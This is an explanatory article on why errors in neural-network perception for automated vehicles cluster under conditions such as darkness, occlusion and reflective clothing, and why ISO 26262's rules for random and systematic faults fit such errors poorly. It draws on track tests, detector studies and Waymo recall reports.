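# Assuring learned perception in road vehicles when its failures are systematic rather than random

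## What does it mean for a learned perception module to fail systematically?

Automated vehicles depend on software that uses sensor readings to work out where other vehicles and pedestrians are and which surfaces are clear to drive on. In most current designs, this software is a neural network, called a learned perception module in this role. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on recorded examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads despite hardware and software errors.

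Car makers have long experience with parts that break, but a network that misses a pedestrian in fog is a different problem. Every chip works and the program runs as its developers built it, yet the output is wrong, and it will probably be wrong in much the same way the next time there is fog. Three international standards are relevant. ISO 26262 covers faults in vehicle electronics, ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short although nothing is faulty, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

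### From sensor to driving decision

Most of the data comes from cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a cloud of points in three dimensions. Radar does something similar with radio waves. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi operator Waymo, describes the usual division of labour, in which lidar captures geometry, cameras capture meaning (the text on a sign, the colour of a traffic light), and radar measures velocity and works in rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view. Waymo takes a side in the long dispute over whether cameras alone are enough, but the strengths it lists follow from ordinary physics.

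The network then has to find objects in this data. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe the common method. The network scores many overlapping candidate regions by how likely each is to contain an object. A second step keeps only the best-scoring candidate wherever several overlap. The remaining candidates are the detections for that frame (one camera image or one lidar sweep). A tracker links detections from frame to frame into objects with a position and a speed, and it can retain an object for a while after the detector loses it. The planner uses the tracked objects and predictions of where they will go to choose a path and a speed.

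Newer systems merge some of these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both a list of objects and "embeddings", strings of learned numbers with no fixed human meaning. A second network turns these into predictions and candidate trajectories. Waymo keeps the explicit objects partly so that a separate layer can check the result. A pure end-to-end network, which goes straight from pixels to steering commands, produces no such list, which makes it much harder to tell whether a bad manoeuvre began with a perception error.

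When a module outputs a list of objects, the list can be wrong in three ways. The module can miss a real object (a false negative), report one that does not exist (a false detection, or false positive), or report a real object with the wrong position, size or speed. How much an error matters depends on where it happens. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that the usual detection scores treat a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane the same as a missed car 10 m ahead, though only the second requires the planner to respond.

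How long a failure lasts also matters. Kaul and colleagues ran existing detectors and trackers on public recordings of real driving. In one recording, a tracker reported a phantom object 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 seconds. By their calculation, a planner acting on it would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h unnecessarily. In another, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The braking needed to avoid that vehicle peaked at 2.4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. These effects on driving were calculated from recordings, not observed, and a full driving system might have recovered. But a 16-second miss would be very unlikely if errors were independent from frame to frame.

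### Random and systematic failures

The glossary of EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some form of hardware degradation. For example, a solder joint may crack or a capacitor may age. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but an engineer can test thousands of them, count the failures and calculate a failure rate. The case for redundant hardware depends on multiplying these rates. If two parts each fail independently in one hour out of ten thousand, both fail in the same hour about once in a hundred million hours.

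Systematic failures have a cause that repeats. ISO 26262, as quoted in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), defines a systematic failure as one tied to a certain cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove. The paper's example is a race condition, a software bug in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. ISO 12489, a reliability standard quoted in Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, defines a systematic failure as one that consistently occurs under particular conditions, which is even closer to the case of learned perception.

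ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers both random and systematic failures. It is less clear whether its rules apply to a network that works as built but still misses a pedestrian, though the miss is systematic in the broad sense. Replacing the computer fixes a dead chip, but a new computer running the same network has the same weakness, as does every other car in the fleet. Two copies of the network given the same image miss the same pedestrian, so duplication does not reduce the risk of such a miss as it does for independent hardware failures, whose probabilities multiply.

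### Why the errors follow the input

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers a neural network that looks for no-entry signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, and a wrong answer is repeated every time that image appears.

Pai's description is more accurate for a frozen detector, though some papers describe networks differently. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) refers to the inherently non-deterministic nature of machine-learning models, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* uses similar language. Training does involve chance, so two runs give somewhat different networks. Sensor noise also changes the image slightly from moment to moment, but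 neither effect makes the finished function random. The same is true of a network that also uses earlier frames, like Waymo's, because its input is the whole recent sequence.

No vehicle meets exactly the same image twice, so what matters in practice is that similar scenes tend to give similar errors. Motro and Ghosh treat this as a reasonable assumption, but there are counterexamples. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) describes objects that a detector finds in one frame, loses in the next and finds again in the one after, although the three images are nearly identical. A small change in the input can therefore flip the output. A tracker can bridge a one-frame gap fairly easily, so long gaps are the main concern.

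Some systematic failures begin in the training data. Where the data has no examples, the network has to generalise, and Pai attributes wrong answers on unseen inputs partly to limited sampling of the input space. If a training set contains very few people pushing bicycles at night, the resulting weakness can affect that whole class of scene on every road where it occurs, and is unlikely to be limited to a single image.

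Other gaps begin at the sensor. *PEM* (2023), which presents a model of perception errors for virtual testing, lists factors such as distance, the limits of the field of view, the object's size, colour and material, other objects in the way, and the course of events over time. Lidar, for example, does worse on dark or non-reflective surfaces. Salvi and colleagues add weather, lighting and geography, and warn that a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output in such conditions. Motro and Ghosh reason that most false detections come from stationary features of a place seen from a certain angle, which would mean that the same false detection can recur whenever a car takes the same approach. The measured strength of these effects varies with the sensor and the condition.

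Consecutive frames are also nearly alike, so whatever caused the module to miss a pedestrian in one frame is usually present in the next. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 m between frames, and the fog, the pedestrian's coat and the wall behind the pedestrian are all still there.

Motro and Ghosh show how a tracker can go wrong when it treats a detector's misses as independent. In their example, a lidar detector loses a car for three frames, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. Before the gap, the tracker computes a probability of 0.999 that the car exists. If it treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, three in a row lower that probability to 0.11. If it instead allows for an object being undetectable for a time, the probability falls only to 0.875. The car was still there, and the detector picked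 it up again in the next frame.

### Ten frames in fog

A deterministic error can still have a probability. The chance lies in what the vehicle meets. Pai defines the failure probability of a network as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $x$ runs over all possible inputs, $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network's answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. Everything random in the formula belongs to the road. One consequence is that the same network has a different failure probability in Phoenix than in Hamburg, without any change to its software.

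The formula gives an average over single inputs, and an average hides clustering. Take an invented network that misses a pedestrian in 90% of frames in fog and in 0.1% of frames otherwise, and let fog make up 1% of driving. The average miss rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00999$$

or about 1%. Now suppose that ten misses in a row, one second at ten frames a second, are enough to make the vehicle brake too late. Someone who knows only the average and treats the frames as independent will calculate $0.00999^{10}$, about $10^{-20}$, and conclude that it will never happen. With the weather taken into account, the answer is

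$$0.01 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.99 \times 0.001^{10} \approx 0.0035$$

which is about one pedestrian in 290. Nearly all of it comes from the fog term.

The calculation assumes that the fog covers either all ten frames or none of them, which is fair for a single second. It also assumes that the vehicle meets pedestrians as often in fog as at other times; if people stay at home in fog, the figure falls in proportion. The third assumption, that misses within one kind of weather are independent from frame to frame, is more doubtful. The network may miss a pedestrian in a grey coat in every foggy frame but detect one in a yellow jacket in all of them. In the extreme case where the network misses each pedestrian either always or never, the probability rises to the average miss rate.

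| Assumption about the ten frames | Probability of ten misses in a row |
| --- | --- |
| Every frame independent, at the average rate | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Weather constant, frames independent within it | about 0.0035 |
| Weather constant, each pedestrian missed always or never | about 0.01 |

The average miss rate is the same in all three rows. A test that measures only this rate cannot tell them apart.

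Real designs face the same difficulty. Pai's aircraft system runs a network on twelve successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety target allows a failure to confirm in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, and from this Pai derives a permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image. If the images are independent, the design meets the target, because the probability of seven or more misses in twelve is about 0.00005. But if low sun caused a miss in every image on one approach in ten, and there were no misses on the others, the miss rate would still be 0.1 and the system would fail on one approach in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, uses the independent model only to set the requirements, and insists that verification use correlated images.

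Simulated driving also suggests that the length of gaps in detection matters more than the average detection rate. In the car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of runs without a collision rose until the detection frequency reached about 75%, then stayed flat. The duration of the intervals without any detection had a much larger effect. The exact threshold presumably depends on the simulated vehicle and its planner.

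### What a developer can do with a known weakness

The most direct response to the fog example is not to drive in fog. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving function is designed to work. Excluding fog from the ODD lowers the hypothetical network's miss rate from 1% to 0.1%. This holds only if the vehicle detects the fog in time and responds safely, and fog banks have no sharp edge to detect. Pai uses the same term for a description of the network's inputs, and wants it to include how often each kind of input occurs. The failure probability cannot be calculated without those frequencies.

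Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been taken. In the example, it would include the pedestrians the network misses in clear weather and in the first seconds of an unexpected fog bank, with each miss weighted by the chance that it ends in a collision and by how bad the collision is. Residual risk is never zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

The safety case is the document that defends the decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim about the whole vehicle and breaks it down into smaller claims until each one rests on a test result, an analysis or a record. For learned perception, the hard step is connecting claims about the vehicle to claims about the perception module. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) takes two sample claims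 from an earlier template for autonomous vehicles. One is that the vehicle has on average at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that its detector correctly identifies the traffic lights in 87% of images. Nothing in the template connects the two. The paper proposes connecting them through sequences of misperceptions, such as the run of frames in which a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle and pulls out in front of it. The 87% figure can't connect them because it would be the same whether the missed lights were scattered across a city or all at one junction that faces the setting sun.

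## Under which conditions do perception errors cluster, and by how much?

The invented network in the fog example missed pedestrians 900 times as often in fog as in clear weather. Measured differences between conditions vary widely. Some are a few percentage points, while in other cases a car that brakes for a pedestrian in plain clothes does not brake at all for the same pedestrian in reflective clothing.

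On a test track, engineers can change only the pedestrian's clothing, so a change in the result comes from the clothing. Researchers who sort recorded street scenes into groups can only show that errors are more common under a condition, not that the condition causes them. If a detector misses people more often when they are standing still, their posture may be the cause, or people may tend to stand still in crowds, where they block each other from view.

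### Light and clothing

The best causal evidence concerns pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a car's sensors detect a person in its path. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. All three used forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. Each drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult mannequin moving along a crosswalk. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints and limbs. There was either no street lighting or lighting that averaged 10 or 20 lux. US authorities recommend 20 lux for crosswalks.

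The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53 (2%). These percentages do not estimate how often the cars would hit people on real roads, because Kidd and Spivey chose the mix of conditions and stopped repeating a condition once a car had clearly responded or clearly failed to.

The differences within each car are more informative. The Honda did not slow for the jacket or the strips at any level of lighting, but it slowed for the mannequin in plain black or plain white when the street lights were on. The Mazda's average speed reductions with low-beam headlights were as follows.

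| Mannequin's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips went on over black clothing, so they are the only difference between the first and last rows. At 20 lux, the Mazda reduced its speed by 84% without the strips and not at all with them. With three cars and at most three trials per condition, Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests, but the result hardly needs one when a car never responds to a garment.

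The reason for this effect is less certain. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright segments rather than a whole human form. A track test measures everything from the camera to the brakes, so the network may have missed the mannequin or detected it with too little confidence for the braking logic to act. In either case the failure repeats, so for a pedestrian in reflective strips, these two cars behaved much like the extreme case of the fog example, in which the network either always or never misses a given pedestrian.

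Honda called the tests "non-standard" in a statement printed in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). That is accurate, since testing organisations normally use mannequins built and dressed to a fixed specification. But Kidd and Spivey worry that a fixed specification may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin, and the Honda's results fit that worry fairly well.

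Road workers wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent material, not on black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether the fluorescent background would help. AAA, the American motoring association, tested such clothing on four cars: a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each drove at 40 km/h towards a robotic adult pedestrian crossing its path. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. So the fluorescent background does not reliably solve the problem, and whether the clothing helps or hurts depends on the car.

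Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cars in AAA's tests avoided the pedestrian at night in 60% of cases, up from 0% in 2019. The 2025 tests used newer cars, whose hardware may have changed along with their software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining. The Subaru's single collision is stronger evidence that the weakness is avoidable, because that car was tested with the same clothing and in the same darkness as the other two.

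Crash records are consistent with the track tests. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 analysis by Cicchino in which pedestrian braking systems cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. That analysis is observational, but the track tests suggest a plausible cause for the lack of benefit in the dark. This gap matters because nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness.

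Neither test programme varied rain or fog, and AAA used dry asphalt, so their results cover only part of the range of bad driving conditions. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has separately investigated Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust. The test results also do not transfer directly to robotaxis, because their lidar emits its own light.

### Hidden legs, posture and distance

The evidence on the detector alone, without brakes or planner, comes from recorded images. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians, taken from vehicles in 31 European cities. Three were variants of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025. The other five were specialised pedestrian detectors from 2019 to 2022, so their results are partly out of date.

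The miss rate depends on the minimum confidence score a detection needs to count. With that minimum set at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the eight detectors missed an average of 22.5% of the pedestrians. When an ankle, knee or hip was out of view, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher than when the same joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. This weakness would typically affect someone standing behind a parked car with only the head and upper body showing.

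Occlusion plausibly causes much of this difference, since the network has less visual information about a hidden body part. However, the study's data cannot be used to determine how much of the difference is due to any particular joint, because a person whose ankle is hidden behind a car usually has a knee hidden too.

Differences by posture were smaller. The detectors missed people with straight, parallel legs 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or spread legs. Given how common each posture was in the images, this implies miss rates of roughly 27% and 20%. The miss rate was 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with bent ones. For people seen from the side, it was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car. The side view is the most worrying of these because a camera usually sees people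 crossing the road from the side.

Distance is unlikely to explain the posture gaps, although people further away are smaller in the image and harder to classify by posture. Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with only the pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every posture gap kept its direction, and the average gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. Crowding, lighting and clothing remain possible explanations.

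Cascade R-CNN did much better than the other detectors. It missed only 5.6% of pedestrians at the same threshold, and its miss rate was just 2.5 points higher for side views than for back views. Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors tend to be less biased. This is right in percentage points, but not for hidden ankles when the gap is compared with each detector's own miss rate. A hidden left ankle added 6.4 points to Cascade R-CNN's miss rate, slightly more than its overall rate. For the average detector it added 22.7 points, about the same as the overall rate of 22.5%. Cascade R-CNN makes far fewer errors, but they cluster about as strongly around hidden legs, so treating them as independent would be just as wrong.

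Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small version of YOLOv12 further on a set of pedestrian images and found mixed results when they compared it with the original.

| YOLOv12-S at threshold 0.25 | Before further training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall miss rate | 19.8% | 22.9% |
| Added misses when the left ankle is hidden | 32.7 points | 20.9 points |
| Added misses for side view compared with back view | 3.7 points | 7.9 points |

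Only the training changed between the two columns, so it caused the differences between them. More pedestrian data shrank the largest weakness and doubled a smaller one. The overall miss rate rose partly because of the confidence threshold. When detections at any confidence counted, the retrained network missed 3.4% of pedestrians, compared with 5.9% before. A developer who retrains a network to fix one weakness therefore has to measure the others again, at the threshold the vehicle will use.

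Occlusion can also cause problems after a successful detection. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over their response to police and other people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The perception module had apparently read the scene correctly at first, and the problem was how the system acted once the officer was out of view.

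### Age, gender and skin tone

Most studies of which pedestrians detectors miss are older or smaller. Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise three. In 2019, Brandao found that detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. In 2025, Li and colleagues studied age, gender and skin tone under different weather conditions. They found a miss rate 1.19% higher for women than for men, and stronger biases at night, but they labelled the pedestrians by hand and had fewer than 5,000 in each dataset.

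All three studies compare groups of people who happened to appear in recordings, so they do not establish that age or skin tone caused the errors. Children are shorter than adults and fill fewer pixels at the same distance, which could account for some or all of the difference. The skin-tone result is hard to compare with the others because precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and does not directly measure how many people the detector missed. It also comes from detectors that are seven years old. The dependence on light is perhaps the most useful finding, since it suggests that an average over day and night can hide a gap that exists mainly at night.

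Khoshkdahan and colleagues argue that even small differences matter when a large fleet uses the same software. That is true, but the gender difference is far smaller than the effect of hidden legs, and the age difference most needs a controlled test. Comparing child and adult mannequins in the same clothes, place and light would do much to settle the question.

### Rare objects and road layouts

Image collections contain few examples of very unusual objects, so for these the best evidence comes from public roads. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, and Waymo filed six such reports, which it writes itself, between February 2024 and July 2026. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in all six, though its description of the defect usually gives some indication of the cause. It also listed the share of affected vehicles with the defect as 100% in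 every report, as expected when every car runs the same software.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of the harm that hitting it would do;
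- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- no other object nearby gave the car a reason to steer clear.

The perception system detected the pole but gave it too low a damage score. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the weakness. The commentary also raises the question of how the low score got through reviews, simulation and road testing. A likely answer is that testers rarely met all four conditions together, though Waymo has not confirmed this.

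Waymo vehicles also collided with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more between February and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributes them to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, so the count does not separate perception errors from planning errors. A chain across a driveway is thin and returns few laser points, so a detection problem is plausible for some of the sixteen. Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness when NHTSA opened its investigation. It says a November 2024 software release significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but it does not give a rate.

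Construction zones and closed lanes on freeways led to two recalls in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. In those cases, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Phoenix events are therefore better evidence of a perception failure.

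Seven entries into closed lanes on one day are hard to reconcile with independent errors. The probability of an entry is unknown, however, because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when a car might be in one. In the autumn its cars again entered closed lanes, eight times from 1 October to 6 November and three times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three entries came days after another software update meant to reduce exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). After California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events.

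A targeted fix did not remove the cluster. The filings list 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The rate per freeway mile may well have fallen, because the fleet grew in between, but the number of freeway miles in each period is unknown.

### When perception was not the problem

Some of Waymo's other recalls look similar but stem from errors made after perception. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The cars had detected the pickup, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how it would move. Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, and it probably was, but once it arose, the second car was no safer than the first because both made the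 same prediction.

A software update can also create a new cluster of errors. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo issued a correction that November, and a year later NHTSA began examining whether it had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after the correction.

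Flooding most clearly shows the difference between perception and planning failures. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. A better water detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads likely to flood.

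## Why do the ISO 26262 rules for faults not cover these errors?

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, but the Honda and the Mazda that hit mannequins in reflective strips had no reported fault. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2025) traces malfunctions to two root causes, random hardware faults and systematic defects. The standard handles each differently, and neither approach suits a network that never learned to recognise someone.

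### From hazard to integrity level

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a vehicle system, such as the steering, and a list of the ways its malfunction could hurt people. For each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation, engineers rate three things:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive);
- exposure, from E1 to E4, which is how likely the car is to be in that situation;
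- controllability, from C0 to C3, which is how well the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest to control.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full lookup table. When all three ratings are 1 or more, the ASIL depends only on their sum.

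| Severity + exposure + controllability | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM (quality management) means that ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. ASIL D requires the top rating on all three scales. Abbaspour and colleagues give unintended airbag deployment and some self-steering failures as examples of ASIL D, and put the failure of both rear lights at ASIL A. The level applies first to a safety goal, such as preventing unwanted steering, and then to every hardware and software requirement derived from it.

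Exposure describes the situation, not the malfunction. This works well when the two are unrelated, because harm then requires a rare malfunction to coincide with a dangerous situation. With learned perception, the situation can cause the malfunction. A pedestrian in reflective strips on a dark road is rare, which would lower the exposure rating, but the Mazda failed to slow every time it encountered one. The low rating would be correct, but harm would no longer depend on a separate, unlikely malfunction.

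### Numbers for hardware, process for software

For random hardware failures, the ASIL determines numerical targets. Engineers count these failures in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the ASIL D target for failures that violate a safety goal as 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, and Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* gives it as less than one failure per hundred million hours. A million cars each driven 400 hours a year would total 400 million hours, so a system exactly at the target would violate its safety goal about four times a year across that fleet.

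Two further targets apply to the hardware design. The single-point fault metric is roughly the share of the failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal on their own. The latent fault metric measures how well the design avoids faults that stay hidden until a second fault occurs. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* lists the latent-fault targets in the table below.

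| Hardware target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-point fault metric | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent fault metric | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Failures violating a safety goal, per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Both metrics depend on diagnostic coverage, the percentage of a part's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. Suppose a processor has a failure rate of 500 FIT, and every failure would violate an ASIL D safety goal if nothing caught it. A self-test with 99% coverage leaves 5 FIT, which is within the target, but one with 90% coverage leaves 50 FIT, which is five times the target.

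Systematic faults have no such target. The standard's vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a failure rate only for hardware. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring traffic inside vehicle networks, cites the standard as saying that probabilistic methods generally struggle to quantify systematic failures. Part 6, which covers software, relies on a careful process instead. Developers write safety requirements, design the architecture, write and verify each unit of code, then integrate the units and test the result. At each step they check their work against the specification from an earlier step.

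The ASIL determines how rigorous this process has to be. For error handling, for instance, the 2011 edition highly recommends a fallback to reduced function at ASIL C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. The rationale is that software faults are human mistakes, and a more careful process should leave fewer of them. Following the process does not produce an estimate of how many remain, so "ASIL D software" does not mean software that fails less than once in 10⁸ hours. That mistake is easy to make from tables like the one in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which lists ASIL D next to a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

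### Why a network fits neither treatment

The hardware targets don't apply, since no part has degraded. Whether a missed pedestrian counts as a systematic failure depends partly on the edition. The 2011 edition defined a failure as the loss of an element's ability to perform a function as required, with a note that an incorrect specification could be the source. A network that misses a pedestrian has arguably failed in that sense. The 2018 edition drops the note and requires "a fault manifestation", where a fault is an abnormal condition. It also recognises that an error, a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, can arise from unforeseen operating conditions instead of a fault. A miss in fog fits that description of an error quite well. If no fault caused the miss, it is not a failure under the 2018 wording.

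The scope of Part 6 (ISO, 2018) excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, which means how well they do their job when nothing is wrong with them.

A company could ignore the definitions and apply the software rules anyway, but it would soon have trouble with the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how the first edition would handle machine learning. They took up a 2012 argument by Spanfelner and colleagues that the standard assumes developers can specify a component's behaviour completely, which nobody can do for recognising a pedestrian. A set of training images replaces the specification, and that set is always incomplete. Developers can write partial specifications, such as the rule Salay and colleagues suggest that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall. That rule would remove some false detections but would not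 help with a pedestrian the network has missed.

Code review has a similar limit, because the program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it can be free of bugs while the output is wrong. A network that recognises people in fog can differ from one that doesn't only in its learned weights. These weights resemble what ISO calls calibration data, parameter values that developers apply after building the software, such as an engine's idle speed. An engineer can say what the idle speed should be, but nobody can inspect one weight among millions and say whether it is right.

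Code coverage is even less informative. Branch coverage is the percentage of a program's branches that have run during testing. But a typical image network performs the same operations on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all of its code. Coverage can therefore be high even if no test image contains a pedestrian.

Salay and colleagues also counted how many of the standard's software techniques still worked for a trained model. At the time, Part 6 listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. About 40% of those 34 made no sense for a trained model, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a network. Others needed adapting, such as having colleagues walk through the code. Some carried over directly, including tests at the boundaries of the input range and deliberate fault injection,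 which for a network can mean breaking links or changing weights at random. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over were for the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

They proposed fairly moderate changes to the standard, which would state the purpose of each technique instead of its details, require specifications and coverage measures for training data, and relax the demand for a complete specification where perception is involved. They advised against encouraging end-to-end networks, which lack the stable components that the standard assumes. They also doubted that more training data alone could reduce errors enough for high ASILs, and wanted redundant recognisers trained on different data. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted Part 6 requirement by requirement and proposed new requirements to fill the gaps. Both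 analyses predate the 2018 edition, so the counts are out of date, but the problem with specifications remains.

### Could a wrong output count as an ordinary systematic fault?

Salay and colleagues concluded that the existing rules for failure analysis still apply. They reasoned that a flaw in the training data, the learning algorithm or the network's structure can only make wrong outputs more frequent, and that most software failures already take the form of a wrong output for some input. The standard's definition of a systematic failure gives this view some support, because retraining is arguably the kind of design change that removes the cause. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* adds that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind those failures.

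This view is right about the consequences of an error. If the planner's input shows an empty road where a pedestrian is standing, the danger is the same whether a software bug or a gap in the training data caused the error. The view also works where someone made an identifiable mistake, such as labelling cyclists as road signs, because review can find it and retraining can correct it.

A rigorous development process works much less well as a way to show that the network is safe. The usual remedy for a systematic fault is to find and remove it, but a missed pedestrian may not trace back to any one mistake. Retraining can also reduce one weakness and worsen another, as it did with the small YOLOv12 detector. Salay and colleagues themselves say that developers must assume a trained component will fail from time to time. If some errors remain even after a flawless process, the developer needs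 to know how often they occur and under which conditions, and a rigorous process alone cannot show that.

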